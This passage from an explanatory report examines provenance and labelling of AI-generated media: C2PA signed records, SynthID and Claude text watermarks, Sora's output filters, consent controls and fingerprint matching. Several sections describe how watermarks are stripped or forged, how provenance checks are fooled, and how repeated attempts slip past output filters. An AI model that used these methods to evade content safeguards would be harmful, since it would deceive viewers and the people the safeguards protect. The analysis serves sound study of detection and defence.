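Blocking image edits through replies on X still had some value. Before, anyone who saw a woman's photograph there could type a single line beneath it, and her followers would see the result. Having to open another app, upload the photograph and post the result makes it harder to join in on impulse, which probably reduced the pile-ons. It offered no protection from someone who had chosen a particular victim, as the user with the 20-second clip has.

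### Which restrictions changed ordinary behaviour

Udio's download ban had the clearest effect because it removed a feature that people used every day. After the 48 hours ended, most users could no longer download songs, and those who cared enough could subscribe to Suno instead. Universal might count both outcomes as a success for Udio's closed service, but a song made on Suno can still reach Spotify.

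Suno's download caps should affect people who need a licence or continued access to the service. A subscriber who wants to earn money from a song needs a licence, and will probably download the best 20 songs of the month instead of all of them. The subscriber also has to keep the account in good standing to make more songs next month. Console makers rely on a similar dependence when they ban altered machines from online play. This dependence does little to deter someone who needs a single file and is willing to lose the account.

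Visible marks worked on people who had no particular reason to remove them. A logo that ruins an animation or covers someone's face gives honest users a reason to look for a removal site, and fraudsters can use the same site. A small, unobtrusive mark may therefore stay on more videos than a large one, even if it is easier to erase.

Successful circumvention didn't lead any of these companies to abandon a restriction outright. Customers' complaints led Udio to grant its 48-hour reprieve, Google to add its new setting and Stability AI to release version 2.1. Udio and Suno both imposed their limits because of an agreement with a record company. Companies can tolerate a restriction that a few people evade, as long as enough customers and business partners accept it. The person shown in a fake clip has no subscription to cancel or catalogue to license, so the company is under much less pressure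 to make the restriction work for them.

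## What can a signed record of origin show, and when does it go missing?

When Google let people switch off the logo on Gemini's pictures, it kept the signed record of origin. This record can hold much more information than a logo, including which tool made the file and what people changed afterwards. But it is stored alongside the pixels in the file, so a new copy of the picture can easily lack it.

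### How C2PA ties a record to a file

In a paper answering common questions about its standard, C2PA (2025) divides a record into statements about the file, a claim that links those statements to the signer, and a signature. If the service in the running example follows the standard, its server does the following once it has finished the 20-second clip:

1. It writes the statements. One compulsory statement lists what happened to the file. For a video made from a prompt, C2PA's implementation guidance says this must include that the file is new and that a trained AI model produced it.
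2. It calculates a hash of the clip, a short code derived from the file's data, and puts the hash in a second compulsory statement. Changing one pixel gives a completely different code, and nobody has a practical way to make another file with the same one.
3. It combines the statements into the claim and signs the claim with the service's secret key.
4. It adds a certificate, in which an organisation called a certificate authority confirms that the key belongs to the service.
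5. It can also ask an independent timestamp service to confirm that the record existed at that moment.

To check the clip, a program recalculates the hash, verifies the signature, and looks for the certificate authority on a list of trusted authorities. The list is needed because anyone can create a key and sign a file in a broadcaster's name. heise online's *Photo news* explains that web browsers use certificates in much the same way to show a padlock beside an address. Under C2PA's timetable, an interim list of signers closed to new entries on 1 January 2026, and an official list with formal requirements is replacing it.

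If someone trims the clip in an editing program that supports C2PA, the program signs a new record that includes the old one as an "ingredient". The clip can then still be traced to the AI service.

| What the checker finds | What follows | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A valid record from a trusted signer | The signer vouched for these statements, and the protected data hasn't changed since | Whether the statements are true |
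| A record that no longer matches the file | Something changed after signing | Whether a forger or an ordinary website changed it |
| No record | Nothing | Everything about the file's origin |

The last row covers nearly every picture online. IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, samples published images. By July 2026, 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) had a C2PA record, according to IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*. Someone who finds no record has therefore learned almost nothing, since genuine photographs usually lack one too.

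### The clip after it leaves the service

A clip can lose its signed record of origin before it reaches another site. The Decoder found that Sora's own download button kept the record, but saving the same video another ordinary way produced a copy without it.

Most social networks compress videos when people upload them. The compressed clip may look identical, but its data are different, so the hash in the old record no longer matches. If the site copied that record into the new file, a genuine clip would look tampered with. To keep the history intact, the site has to sign a new record that includes the old one as an ingredient.

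That takes some work and some storage. The software engineer Sean Goedecke notes that a record adds tens or hundreds of kilobytes to each file, which becomes expensive for a large social network. The increase is proportionally larger for photographs, since an extra 100 kilobytes would enlarge a 300-kilobyte photograph by a third but a ten-megabyte video by only 1%.

A screenshot or screen recording also has no record, because the phone makes a new file from what is on the display.

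The user in the running example may therefore not need to remove the signed record, because the site where they post the clip will probably do so.

### Proving that something is real

Copy protection fails because the person holding the file wants it removed, and one unlocked copy was enough to defeat a film studio's encryption. The holder of an honest file, however, wants to keep its signed record. A news photographer whose picture comes under suspicion can produce the original with its record, and that one intact copy is enough to support the photographer, however many stripped copies are in circulation.

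For the same reason, signed records are poor at exposing fakes. The maker of a deceptive clip wants to remove the record and can do so without breaking any encryption. Synthetic media that keeps its record mostly comes from people who don't mind viewers knowing it is synthetic, such as advertisers and people sharing jokes.

If someone alters a real photograph, comparing it with the photographer's signed original can reveal the change. But the person shown in the 20-second clip has no original to produce, because the event never happened.

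Young and colleagues expect attention to move from labelling synthetic media back to confirming what is genuine, and call "certifying reality itself" a priority. Some organisations have started doing this. PetaPixel's *YouTube's New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future* (2024) described a "Captured with a camera" notice for videos whose records confirm that nobody has altered the picture or sound. In October 2026, Government Communications' *Content Credentials* announced a trial of such records on some of the British government's own material.

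### Who signs

Signing cameras are still mostly expensive models for professionals. Young and colleagues list the Leica M11-P, Canon's EOS R1 and R5 Mark II, and Nikon's Z6 III, as well as Google's Pixel 10 phone, which could bring signing to many more people. Apple is now engaging with content authenticity efforts, according to PetaPixel's *Apple, Content Authenticity, and the War to Prove What's Real* (2026).

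OpenAI and Google sign the output of their main AI image and video tools. Meta AI adds an unsigned label in ordinary metadata. People who run open-weight models at home can leave out both the signature and the label.

C2PA had more than 300 member organisations in September 2025, but membership doesn't oblige a company to show records to its users. TikTok, already a general member, joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026 (The News International, *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling*, 2026).

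### What platforms did with the records

In October 2025, reporters made a video with Sora and confirmed that its record contained the text "Created using Generative AI" and listed OpenAI as the issuer. They then posted it on eight social platforms with the default settings. According to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), all eight removed the record. Only YouTube showed viewers a notice, in the video's expandable description. The notice read "Altered or synthetic content" and didn't mention AI.

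Indicator, a publication about online deception, ran a larger test that month, which gives a better idea of how often platforms label synthetic media than one clip can. It used 516 posts of AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest labelled the largest share, 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but none from other companies' tools, while Google and Meta often failed to label material from their own tools.

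Google told the Post that adoption would take time. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the records but sometimes use them only internally. Even if that is true, internal use doesn't help someone looking at the clip.

Indicator repeated its test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

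IPTC traced many of the failures to mismatched formats. LinkedIn recognised everything from OpenAI and Google but nothing from Meta, because it read C2PA records but not ordinary metadata. Pinterest read both but couldn't interpret the more complex records that Google used. Both platforms recognised material from two of the three companies, which fits their scores of 67%. Instagram seemed to look only for ordinary metadata.

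Platforms could fix most of these failures by agreeing on formats and reading records before compressing the files. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, said they had the talent to do this "tomorrow" and needed only the will. A California law is due to require large platforms to keep and display such records from January 2027. The failures didn't come from weak cryptography, and nobody in the tests was trying to hide anything. Even a platform that handled records perfectly would miss a clip whose maker had removed the record before posting it.

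### Finding a lost record again

A service can keep its own copy of each record and use an invisible watermark or a fingerprint to find the right one. The watermark contains a reference number for the record. A fingerprint can match several similar files, so C2PA recommends that a person review the result.

Young and colleagues examined how well the three methods work together. They assumed that a service had signed a file on secure servers, added a watermark, stored a fingerprint and linked all three in its databases. They listed 60 combinations of results that a checker might get after various attacks and errors. Only 20 gave high confidence about the file's origin. In 16 of these, the file still had a valid record, and in the other four, a watermark led to a stored record whose hash matched the file exactly.

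The requirement for an exact match severely limits recovery. The watermark can restore full confidence if a website removes the record but leaves the rest of the file unchanged. But most websites also compress the clip. The watermark may still lead to the stored record, but the hash won't match, so the checker can't rule out that someone changed something important.

Young and colleagues advise public checking tools to show only high-confidence results and to leave weaker evidence to investigators. For the 20-second clip, a public tool would then show nothing, even if it could still detect the service's own watermark. This seems too cautious for a viewer who only wants to know whether an AI tool was involved.

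Someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph can use an AI tool to make a trivial change, such as removing a pebble. The new signed record correctly lists an AI edit, but a site that shortens this to "AI-generated" would mislead its users. Young and colleagues call this a reversal attack. They recommend showing where the picture was edited and a small copy of the original, so that viewers can judge whether the edit mattered.

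The opposite problem is a synthetic picture with a valid record that presents it as human work. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) concerns files that have both such a record and an AI watermark. The disagreement gives an investigator a concrete reason to look further, as *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out. But a checker following Young and colleagues' procedure would stop as soon as it found a valid record and never look for the watermark.

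### Faulty signers

A signing camera contains a secret key and belongs to the person who might misuse it. DVD players had the same weakness. The owner can misuse the camera without extracting the key, by making it sign the wrong picture.

Nikon introduced signing on the Z6 III on 27 August 2025, mainly for news organisations. Eight days later it confirmed a fault, according to the customer email in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*, and suspended the service. The photographer Adam Horshack had shown that the camera would sign pictures it hadn't taken, including an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported that Nikon would withdraw every certificate it had issued.

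Suspending the service only stopped more photographers from getting certificates, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explained. Withdrawing the certificates works only if checkers look for withdrawals, and some didn't. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (April 2026), Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues found that, months after the withdrawal, one of Adobe's checkers still accepted a fake signed by the Nikon. Another checker rejected the same image. Neither showed that Nikon had withdrawn the certificate, although both had passed C2PA's conformance programme.

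The team, which included a researcher from the US National Security Agency, could also change the date shown for one signed image and the location shown for a photograph from a Pixel 10 Pro. Checkers displayed the false details without a warning. An unaltered image from an Arizona government trial passed verification in January 2025 but failed a year later. The team advised against relying on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

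C2PA has answers to some of these problems. It said in its 2025 paper that a trusted timestamp added before a certificate expires keeps a record valid for longer. Certificates can also state how well the device protects its key, so checkers can trust a secure phone more than an ordinary computer. Golaszewski and colleagues acknowledged that version 2.3 of the standard and the Pixel 10 Pro had adopted some of their suggestions, but said that version 2.4, published in April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

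None of these faults lets someone forge a signature without access to a trusted key or device. But they matter in disputes over whether a photograph is genuine, the use for which signed records otherwise seem best suited. A newspaper would be wise to treat a valid record as one piece of evidence and still ask the photographer for the frames taken just before and after.

### A photograph of a screen

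A working camera can also produce a misleading record. If someone photographs an AI-generated picture on a good screen, the camera signs the photograph. The record is accurate about which camera took the photograph and when, but a viewer may wrongly conclude that the photograph shows a real scene.

Better keys and stricter certificates don't help when someone photographs a screen, because the signature is genuine. Sony's signing cameras can add depth measurements, which help to distinguish a real scene from a flat screen. They probably help less with a distant landscape, where everything is so far away that the depth readings are nearly the same.

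Knowing who signed a record may help more than knowing only the make of camera. A news agency that signs its photographers' work puts its reputation behind each picture and can discipline someone who cheats. A stranger has no such reason to be honest if the record identifies only the make of camera. Refilming the 20-second clip from a screen with a signing device could replace its "AI" record with a "camera" record, which is worse than having no record.

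### People who can't sign their names

Identifying the signer can endanger someone who needs anonymity. Masnick (2026), writing on the technology site Techdirt, described a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary maker uses editing software that signs its output, because her distributors require it. She gave her name, email address and country when she installed the software. She later wants to send reporters footage of corporate wrongdoing without revealing who she is. If the software includes her details in the record, the file could identify her, even though she never used AI.

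C2PA lets people remove some sensitive details and asks companies to make signing optional. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, warns that individual products could override these protections. Microsoft has published a prototype that lets people sign under a pseudonym or anonymously, so a checker can confirm the signature without learning the signer's name.

Privacy also explains two of the weaknesses that Golaszewski and colleagues found. C2PA made checks for withdrawn certificates optional because a check can reveal to the certificate authority what someone is looking at. It also let devices leave location data unsigned so that people could delete it later, but this lets others replace it. The team proposed ways to protect privacy without either weakness, including extra signatures for deletions.

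The documentary maker could delete the whole record. That would do her little harm today, but it would do more if signing became common. Suppose that half of a set of disputed videos are fake and that no fake has a record. If two in 1,000 genuine videos have one, a missing record raises the chance that a video is fake from 50% to only 50.05%. If 90% of genuine videos had one, the chance would rise to 91%, and her footage would be as suspect as the fakes. Young and colleagues raise the same concern about people who film human rights abuses on devices that can't sign footage.

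## How well do invisible watermarks survive copying and editing?

An invisible watermark is part of the picture or sound, so it remains when a website removes a file's metadata. A screenshot copies it too. But every crop, compression or re-recording changes the media a little, and the detector has to find the mark in the altered copy.

### How a mark gets into a picture or a song

Google's SynthID is the best-documented system in wide use. Google had used it to mark more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025, according to *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI has since adopted it for images (Simons, 2026, *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text*).

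SynthID uses two neural networks. The encoder takes a finished picture and makes small changes to its pixels. The decoder examines a picture and gives it a score, which is high if the mark seems to be there. Engineers train the two together. The encoder marks a picture, a program then alters it as an ordinary user might, and the decoder has to distinguish it from an unmarked picture with the same alteration. Training adjusts both networks to minimise

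average of [error on τ(f(x)) + error on τ(x)], while keeping d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε.

Here x is the original picture, f(x) is the marked version, and τ is a randomly chosen everyday edit. The function d measures how different two pictures look, and ε is the largest difference the designers will accept.

The same approach works for sound. *Watermarking for AI Content Detection* (2025), a review, describes watermarks for synthetic speech and AI-composed music.

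Some systems add the mark while the model is generating the picture, which can avoid any loss of quality. Google adds it afterwards so that one mark works for all its models, present and future. Google can keep improving the decoder, but not the marks in pictures that people have already downloaded.

### How a mark gets into text

A watermark in text has to be in the choice of words, because there are no pixels to alter. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and often several would do equally well. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of describing cold weather as "overcast" or "grey". The model normally uses a random number to choose, but with watermarking it uses a secret key and the preceding few words. Someone with the key can later check whether a passage fits the resulting pattern.

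Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. A simplified form has three steps:

1. The key and the preceding words assign every possible next word a score of 0 or 1, with equal chances.
2. The model draws two candidates at random, using its usual probabilities.
3. The program keeps the candidate with the higher score, or either one if the scores are equal.

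If "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely, both draws give the same word half the time, and that word has a 50% chance of scoring 1. When the draws give different words, there is a 75% chance that at least one scores 1. Overall, the chosen word has a 62.5% chance of scoring 1, compared with 50% in text written without the key. The scores change with the preceding words, so the model doesn't favour "grey" in general.

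After 200 such choices, marked text would contain about 125 ones and ordinary text about 100. Ordinary text would reach 125 by chance only about once in 4,000 passages. A short passage is weaker evidence. After 20 choices, marked text would have 12 or 13 ones, and ordinary text would have at least 13 about 13% of the time. If only one word is correct, both draws give that word, so the choice adds no evidence of the mark. For the same reason, Anthropic expects the mark to be weaker in computer code and factual passages.

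### Detection and false alarms

The detection rate is the share of marked items that a detector finds. The false-positive rate is the share of unmarked items that it flags. A watermark is robust if its detection rate stays high after people copy or edit the marked items. Whoever runs the detector sets the threshold, which is the score an item must reach to count as marked. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives but misses more marks, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

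Suppose a platform receives 100 million uploads a day, of which 20 million came from AI services that mark their output. If 90% of the marks survive, the platform finds 18 million and misses 2 million. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it also wrongly flags 80,000 of the other 80 million uploads. Lowering that rate to one in a million would reduce the wrong flags to 80.

At the 0.1% rate, only about one flag in 226 is wrong, which may be acceptable for a small label. That share rises sharply when marked items are rare. If only 100,000 of the uploads had been marked, the platform would find 90,000 of them and wrongly flag 99,900 others. Just over half of its flags would be wrong, even though the detector was as accurate as before.

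Gowal and colleagues control the false-positive rate by comparing each picture's score with the scores of pictures they know to be unmarked:

p = (1 + number of unmarked pictures with at least as high a score) / (n + 1),

where n is the number of unmarked pictures in the comparison. If the detector flags a picture only when p is 0.001 or less, its false-positive rate will be at most 0.1%, as long as the comparison pictures resemble the ones people upload. Since p can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), a guarantee of one in a million requires at least 999,999 comparison pictures. The detector can also decline to answer when a score is unclear.

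### Strength, quality and information

A stronger mark survives more editing but is easier to see. Marks can also carry information, called a payload, such as a reference number for a stored record of where the media came from. A longer payload is harder to hide and harder to read back after editing.

Gowal and colleagues asked people to look for visible flaws in pictures, collecting 10,000 ratings for each of several watermarks, half on marked pictures and half on unmarked ones. StegaStamp, a research system from 2020, survived noise and compression very well but added more visible flaws than any other watermark tested. SynthID-O, the version of SynthID that Google offers to partners, added the fewest.

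Some pictures, such as a logo in two flat colours or a sparse pencil drawing, are hard for any system to watermark because they have few places to hide a mark. Gowal and colleagues suggest leaving some of these unmarked, since protecting them would mean weakening the mark on everything else. If a system does this, a missing mark doesn't prove that a picture came from somewhere else.

### Ordinary copying and editing

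Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O and seven rival watermarks on 10,000 photographs. They applied 30 everyday edits, first at random strengths and then at the most severe strength they considered reasonable. The table shows how many watermarks each detector found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The best rival differs from row to row.

| Type of edit | SynthID-O, random strength | Best rival, random strength | SynthID-O, most severe | Best rival, most severe |
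|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping, rotation and similar | 99.98% | 84.34% | 99.97% | 76.04% |
| Compression and other quality loss | 99.99% | 100% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Several edits combined | 99.96% | 96.08% | 98.06% | 55.96% |
| All 30 edits | 99.98% | 90.62% | 99.72% | 83.37% |

If it detected 99.72% of marked uploads, the platform in the earlier example would miss 56,000 a day instead of 2 million. The comparison may overstate SynthID-O's advantage somewhat, because Google chose the edits and trains its system to withstand edits of this kind. Google also used ordinary photographs, which are easier to mark than logos and drawings. But the gap on cropping and rotation is large, and those are among the most common edits people make to pictures.

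The payload is more fragile than the mark itself. SynthID-O can carry 136 bits (ones and zeros), and its decoder read 99.59% of them correctly after edits of random strength. If the errors were independent, the chance of reading all 136 correctly would be

0.9959^136 ≈ 57%.

At the most severe strength, the decoder read 98.07% of the bits correctly, and the same calculation gives about 7% of payloads surviving without errors. The real share would be higher if, as is probable, the errors cluster in the worst-damaged pictures. Designers can also add spare bits to correct errors. Even so, a platform may sometimes detect a picture's mark without being able to read which record it refers to.

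A screenshot usually resizes the picture, may crop it, and often compresses it, so a watermark that survives those edits should normally survive a screenshot. Filming a screen does more damage, so detection rates measured after software edits may overstate how often a watermark survives filming.

The 20-second clip has about 600 frames at 30 frames per second, and a detector needs to find the mark in only some of them. But a website compresses all the frames in much the same way, so if the compression destroys the mark in one frame, it will probably destroy it in many others.

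Engineers can design audio watermarks to survive re-recording, as they did with Cinavia. But *SoK* (2025), which surveyed 22 audio watermarks and reproduced nine, warns that later processing by a generative model could unintentionally weaken a watermark.

Text watermarks have no analog hole. The mark survives when someone photographs a page, reads it aloud to a typist or copies it by hand, because the words stay the same. Only changing the words affects it. Anthropic expects the mark to remain detectable after light editing, but replacing every word removes it.

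### Deliberate removal

Everyday edits are an easier test for an invisible watermark than deliberate removal, because they aren't aimed at the mark. Researchers have published successful attacks that remove invisible watermarks from both images and text. Gowal and colleagues aim to make attacks on SynthID as difficult and expensive as possible, particularly for outsiders who have only the watermarked images to work with, but they don't expect perfect security.

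There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that any mark can be permanent. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark "strong" if an attacker with limited computing power can't erase it without seriously damaging the quality of the output. They proved that strong watermarking is impossible under two assumptions:

- The attacker can tell whether another response to the same prompt is at least as good as the marked one.
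- The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and enough of these changes could lead to practically any other good response.

If both hold, an efficient attacker can almost always obtain an unmarked output of equal quality. The attacker needs neither the secret key nor an AI model as capable as the one that produced the original.

The reason is that a detector with a low false-positive rate has to classify nearly all good essays on a topic as unmarked, including those people might write themselves. Unmarked good essays therefore always far outnumber marked ones. Zhang and colleagues tested the result on three text watermarks. Average detection scores fell from between 3.5 and 8.2 standard deviations above chance to below the usual cut-off of about 1.6. Quality, as rated by GPT-4, fell only slightly.

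The theorem allows the attacker to end up with a different essay, as long as it would earn the same grade. A student may be happy with that, but someone who needs a document's exact wording has much less freedom to change it. The user with the 20-second clip is in between, because the clip has to show the same person doing much the same thing, but the background and camera angle may not matter.

The theorem also allows what Zhang and colleagues call weak watermarks, which withstand only a specified range of changes. These can keep AI-generated text out of the data that companies use to train new models, and make cheating or mass-produced misinformation less convenient. SynthID's results on everyday edits concern this limited kind of robustness.

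*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the two assumptions hold in practice for text. The best automatic judge of quality in the study scored only about 77% on a standard accuracy measure. Heavily altered texts still resembled their originals enough that, in all 4,555 tests, AI models could tell which of two originals a text had come from after up to 1,000 changes. Attempts to remove three watermarks succeeded 26% of the time, or about 10% once human reviewers had excluded texts whose quality had suffered.

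These experiments are good evidence that removal was harder in early 2025 than the theorem might suggest. But the successful 26% show that a text can lose any detectable mark and still resemble its original. The results also depend on the AI models available at the time. The best judge was a specially trained version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Zhang and colleagues had predicted that both assumptions would become easier to satisfy as models improved.

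The effect of a 10% success rate also depends on how many texts a person can try. Someone with one essay to disguise will probably fail, but someone who needs any one unmarked article and can try with ten different ones has about a 65% chance of success if the attempts are independent.

### Forged marks

People can remove a watermark to hide that media is synthetic. They can also add one to a genuine photograph, which can make real evidence look fake and may leave an honest photographer worse off than if there were no watermarks at all.

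Google trains SynthID to make each mark depend on the picture it belongs to, so copying a mark to another picture shouldn't work. Gowal and colleagues also suggest a second check, using fingerprints of everything the service has generated. If a picture carries the service's mark but matches none of its fingerprints, someone may have forged the mark. This check becomes expensive for a large service, and the number of false matches grows with the database, so the service may have to delete old fingerprints. A missing match could then mean either that the mark was forged or that the picture's fingerprint was deleted.

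These defences don't stop reversal attacks, because an AI tool that makes a trivial change to a real photograph adds a genuine mark.

### Who should have the detector?

Journalists need a detector to check suspicious videos, and social networks need one to label uploads. But unlimited access also helps people who want to defeat the watermark, because they can check whether they have succeeded. Publishing the detector itself is even riskier. Gowal and colleagues consider removal particularly easy when attackers have the detection model, and they expect forgery to become the more important threat.

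Keeping the detector private means everyone else has to trust the company's answers. As a compromise, Google gave trusted testers access to its verification service in 2025. The public can now also check pictures through Gemini and Google Search. A company that runs the detector on its own servers can limit how many checks each person makes and update the detector when someone finds a weakness.

Keeping a detector secret makes an attack harder, but the theorem applies to secret detectors too. Gowal and colleagues hope that future marks will contain cryptographic signatures, which anyone could check without being able to create them. Signatures would need a larger payload, which would make it harder to keep the mark robust without reducing quality.

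A social network also needs a separate detector for each type of mark, and has to run them all on every upload. Gowal and colleagues expect detection to run far more often than marking, so a slow detector could be a bigger obstacle than a slow encoder. OpenAI's use of SynthID helps, since its images and Google's share one system.

### Suno's audio marks

On 6 August 2026, Suno said it would adopt audio watermarks and fingerprints "in the coming weeks". In *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly*, Suno's chief executive, Shulman (2026), wrote that the technology was durable and resistant to tampering, but gave no test results. Engadget's *Suno is adding audio watermarks so AI-generated songs are more easily identifiable* noted that it wasn't clear how the system would work. A month later, Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* still described the plan as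 a commitment.

The watermark is mainly meant to help distributors and streaming services detect fraud. Shulman left artists and platforms to decide what to tell listeners, so a song could carry the watermark without a visible label. The watermark alone is enough to support Suno's download caps if it survives when a subscriber records a song instead of downloading it.

Music from Suno's professional users will be harder to detect and label. A producer might combine a generated drum part with a human singer and a real guitar. The detector would have to find a mark in one layer of the mix, and the streaming service would have to decide how much generated sound makes a song "AI". Gowal and colleagues list partly synthetic media among the unsolved problems for watermarking.

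### Anthropic's text watermark

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would watermark their text to comply with European transparency rules. *The Latest Anthropic Claude Models Contain AI Text Watermarks* (Hopkins, 2026) reported that the latest models contained the watermark by October. Google had been doing something similar with Gemini since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work*, but Anthropic's announcement provoked much more argument.

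The evidence that the mark makes Claude's writing worse, as some users feared, is weak. Anthropic found no effect in its own tests and cites a Google experiment in which Gemini's users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally. Unlike a forensic mark, Claude's mark carries nothing that identifies the user.

The more serious objections concern people who use Claude only to improve their own work. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) pointed out that a press office could write a statement itself, ask Claude to tidy or translate it, and get back text with an AI watermark. Anthropic answered that proofreading changes too few words for the watermark to be reliably detectable. The earlier calculation supports this, since even 20 free choices provide very little evidence of a watermark.

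Claude chooses every word of a translation, so if a researcher writes a paper in Polish and has Claude translate it into English, the whole translation will carry the watermark. The watermark correctly indicates that Claude was involved, but it can't show that the ideas and argument were the researcher's.

Masnick (2026), in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, argued that a detector reduces all these uses to whether someone used AI at all, and that people hostile to AI would use it to accuse others of cheating. He noted that the European code doesn't require companies to mark text that a model has only corrected or translated, but accepted that such text would be hard to separate from fully generated text. Anthropic applies the mark worldwide and says it has no durable way to limit it by region. Masnick found this hard to believe because websites routinely restrict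 features by country.

False alarms would add to the problem, and Anthropic's explanation doesn't give an error rate. If a university checked 50,000 honest essays with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would wrongly flag about 50 of them. Students who cheated could have used an unmarked model or rewritten their essays thoroughly, so a high proportion of those flagged might be honest students or careless cheats.

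In August, Anthropic promised to offer a detection service soon, and its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* said the company would help outsiders detect the marks. A writer accused of using AI needs access to that service to challenge a result, but wider access also makes accusations easier. A negative result wouldn't fully clear the writer, because the service would detect only Claude's mark and another company's model could have written the text.

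## What can be controlled on servers and at the point of upload?

A company can run a watermark detector on its own servers, where users can't alter it or switch it off. Several controls that don't need a watermark can run there too. The 20-second clip passes through the servers of the AI service that creates it and those of the site where the user posts it, and the user controls neither.

### Refusing the request

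The AI service can stop a clip before the user has anything to copy, either by refusing the prompt or by making the video and then withholding it. OpenAI tested the second method for Sora 2. It collected thousands of prompts from people trying to defeat its rules, ran them through a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and graded the videos. It then measured how many of the harmful videos its output checks blocked and how many of the harmless ones they let through.

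| Type of content | Harmful videos blocked | Harmless videos allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual, without a real person's likeness | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| Sexual, with a real person's likeness | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 97.0% |
| Forbidden political persuasion | 95.5% | 98.7% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 99.1% |

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, and 1,000 of them would produce a sexual video of a real person. At the rates in the second row, the output check would stop 984 of those, miss 16, and withhold about 24,000 harmless videos. The real number of mistaken refusals would probably be lower, because ordinary requests, such as one for a talking cat, look less like forbidden ones than the test prompts did. Prompt checks, which these figures exclude, should also stop some of the 16.

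But people can try again. If each attempt had a 1.6% chance of getting past the check, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be

1 − 0.984^50 ≈ 55%.

If the service suspended an account after five blocked attempts, the chance would fall to about 8%. An output check therefore works much better with a limit on refused requests. Volume limits, such as Suno's download caps, mostly hinder people who need a lot of material, and someone who wants a single clip may never reach them. Either kind of limit is weak if a user can open a new account in a minute, so services may ask for a payment card or a phone number.

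### Consent for a real person's likeness

The running clip may not break any content rule, and no filter can detect a caption that the user will add later on another site. If the service asks whether the person agreed to appear, it doesn't have to guess what the clip is for.

Sora blocked videos of real people unless they had opted in. According to OpenAI, people who opted in chose who could use their likeness, could withdraw permission at any time, and could see every video that included them, even other people's drafts. At launch, OpenAI also restricted uploads of realistic pictures of people.

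A service can recognise people who have registered with it, but not a private person who hasn't. The limit on uploads dealt with this gap. A service can either refuse all realistic pictures of people or trust the user's word that the person agreed. Refusing them all is safer, but it also stops someone who only wants to animate an old family photograph.

Someone who agrees to appear in videos hasn't agreed to every video. They may have let a friend use their likeness for jokes and then found a draft they hated. They can delete the draft from the service and withdraw permission for future videos, but the friend may already have recorded it.

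### An index of everything the service has made

A service may still be able to recognise its own clips after they have left its servers. OpenAI said it had internal image and audio search tools that could trace videos back to Sora "with high accuracy". It gave no accuracy figure and didn't explain how the tools worked.

Services usually build such an index by calculating a fingerprint of every clip at creation and storing it with the time and the account. When someone reports a suspicious video, the service calculates its fingerprint and looks for close matches in the index. This can work even if the video has lost all its labels.

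A large index needs very accurate fingerprints. Suppose it contains a billion clips, and the chance that an unrelated video matches any one of them is one in a billion. The chance that the video matches at least one clip by accident is then

1 − (1 − 10^−9)^(10^9) ≈ 63%.

If the chance of a false match with each clip were one in a trillion, the total chance would be about 0.1%. That is low enough for tracing, since an employee can compare the two videos before anyone acts. It would be less suitable for a social network that checked 100 million uploads a day, because about 100,000 of them would be falsely matched.

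OpenAI kept its search tools internal, so a journalist or a person shown in a video would have had to ask OpenAI to search for it. The index also covered only OpenAI's own videos, so failing to find a match didn't prove that a video was real. Now that Sora has closed, the index can help only if OpenAI keeps it running.

### Matching uploads against known files

The site where the user posts the clip can run a similar search on every upload. The site needs a list of fingerprints, which could come from the AI service, as Udio plans for its songs, or from people who have already found a harmful copy.

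StopNCII, a service run by the British charity SWGfL, keeps a list of fingerprints of intimate images that adults don't want shared. Someone selects the image on their own phone or computer, which calculates the fingerprint and sends only that to StopNCII. Participating companies then look for matches among uploads to their sites. Someone afraid of who might see the image can therefore use the service without showing it to a stranger.

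If the 20-second clip were intimate, its subject could use this service even if the clip had no label and came from an unknown AI tool. But they would first need a copy, and many people don't learn that such a clip exists until someone has posted it. The list can then block further uploads to participating sites if the fingerprint still matches after any editing and compression.

Fingerprints can work on badly damaged media. López-Ayala, Garcia de la Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI-generated music detection in real-world broadcast monitoring*, used them to find known songs in recordings from an archive covering more than 4,200 television channels. The archive's sound was roughly telephone quality, and people often talked over the music, but the researchers still found enough matches for 40 hours of test material. They didn't measure how many songs the fingerprints missed, so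 the study doesn't show how reliable matching is in these conditions.

### Detecting synthetic media without a mark

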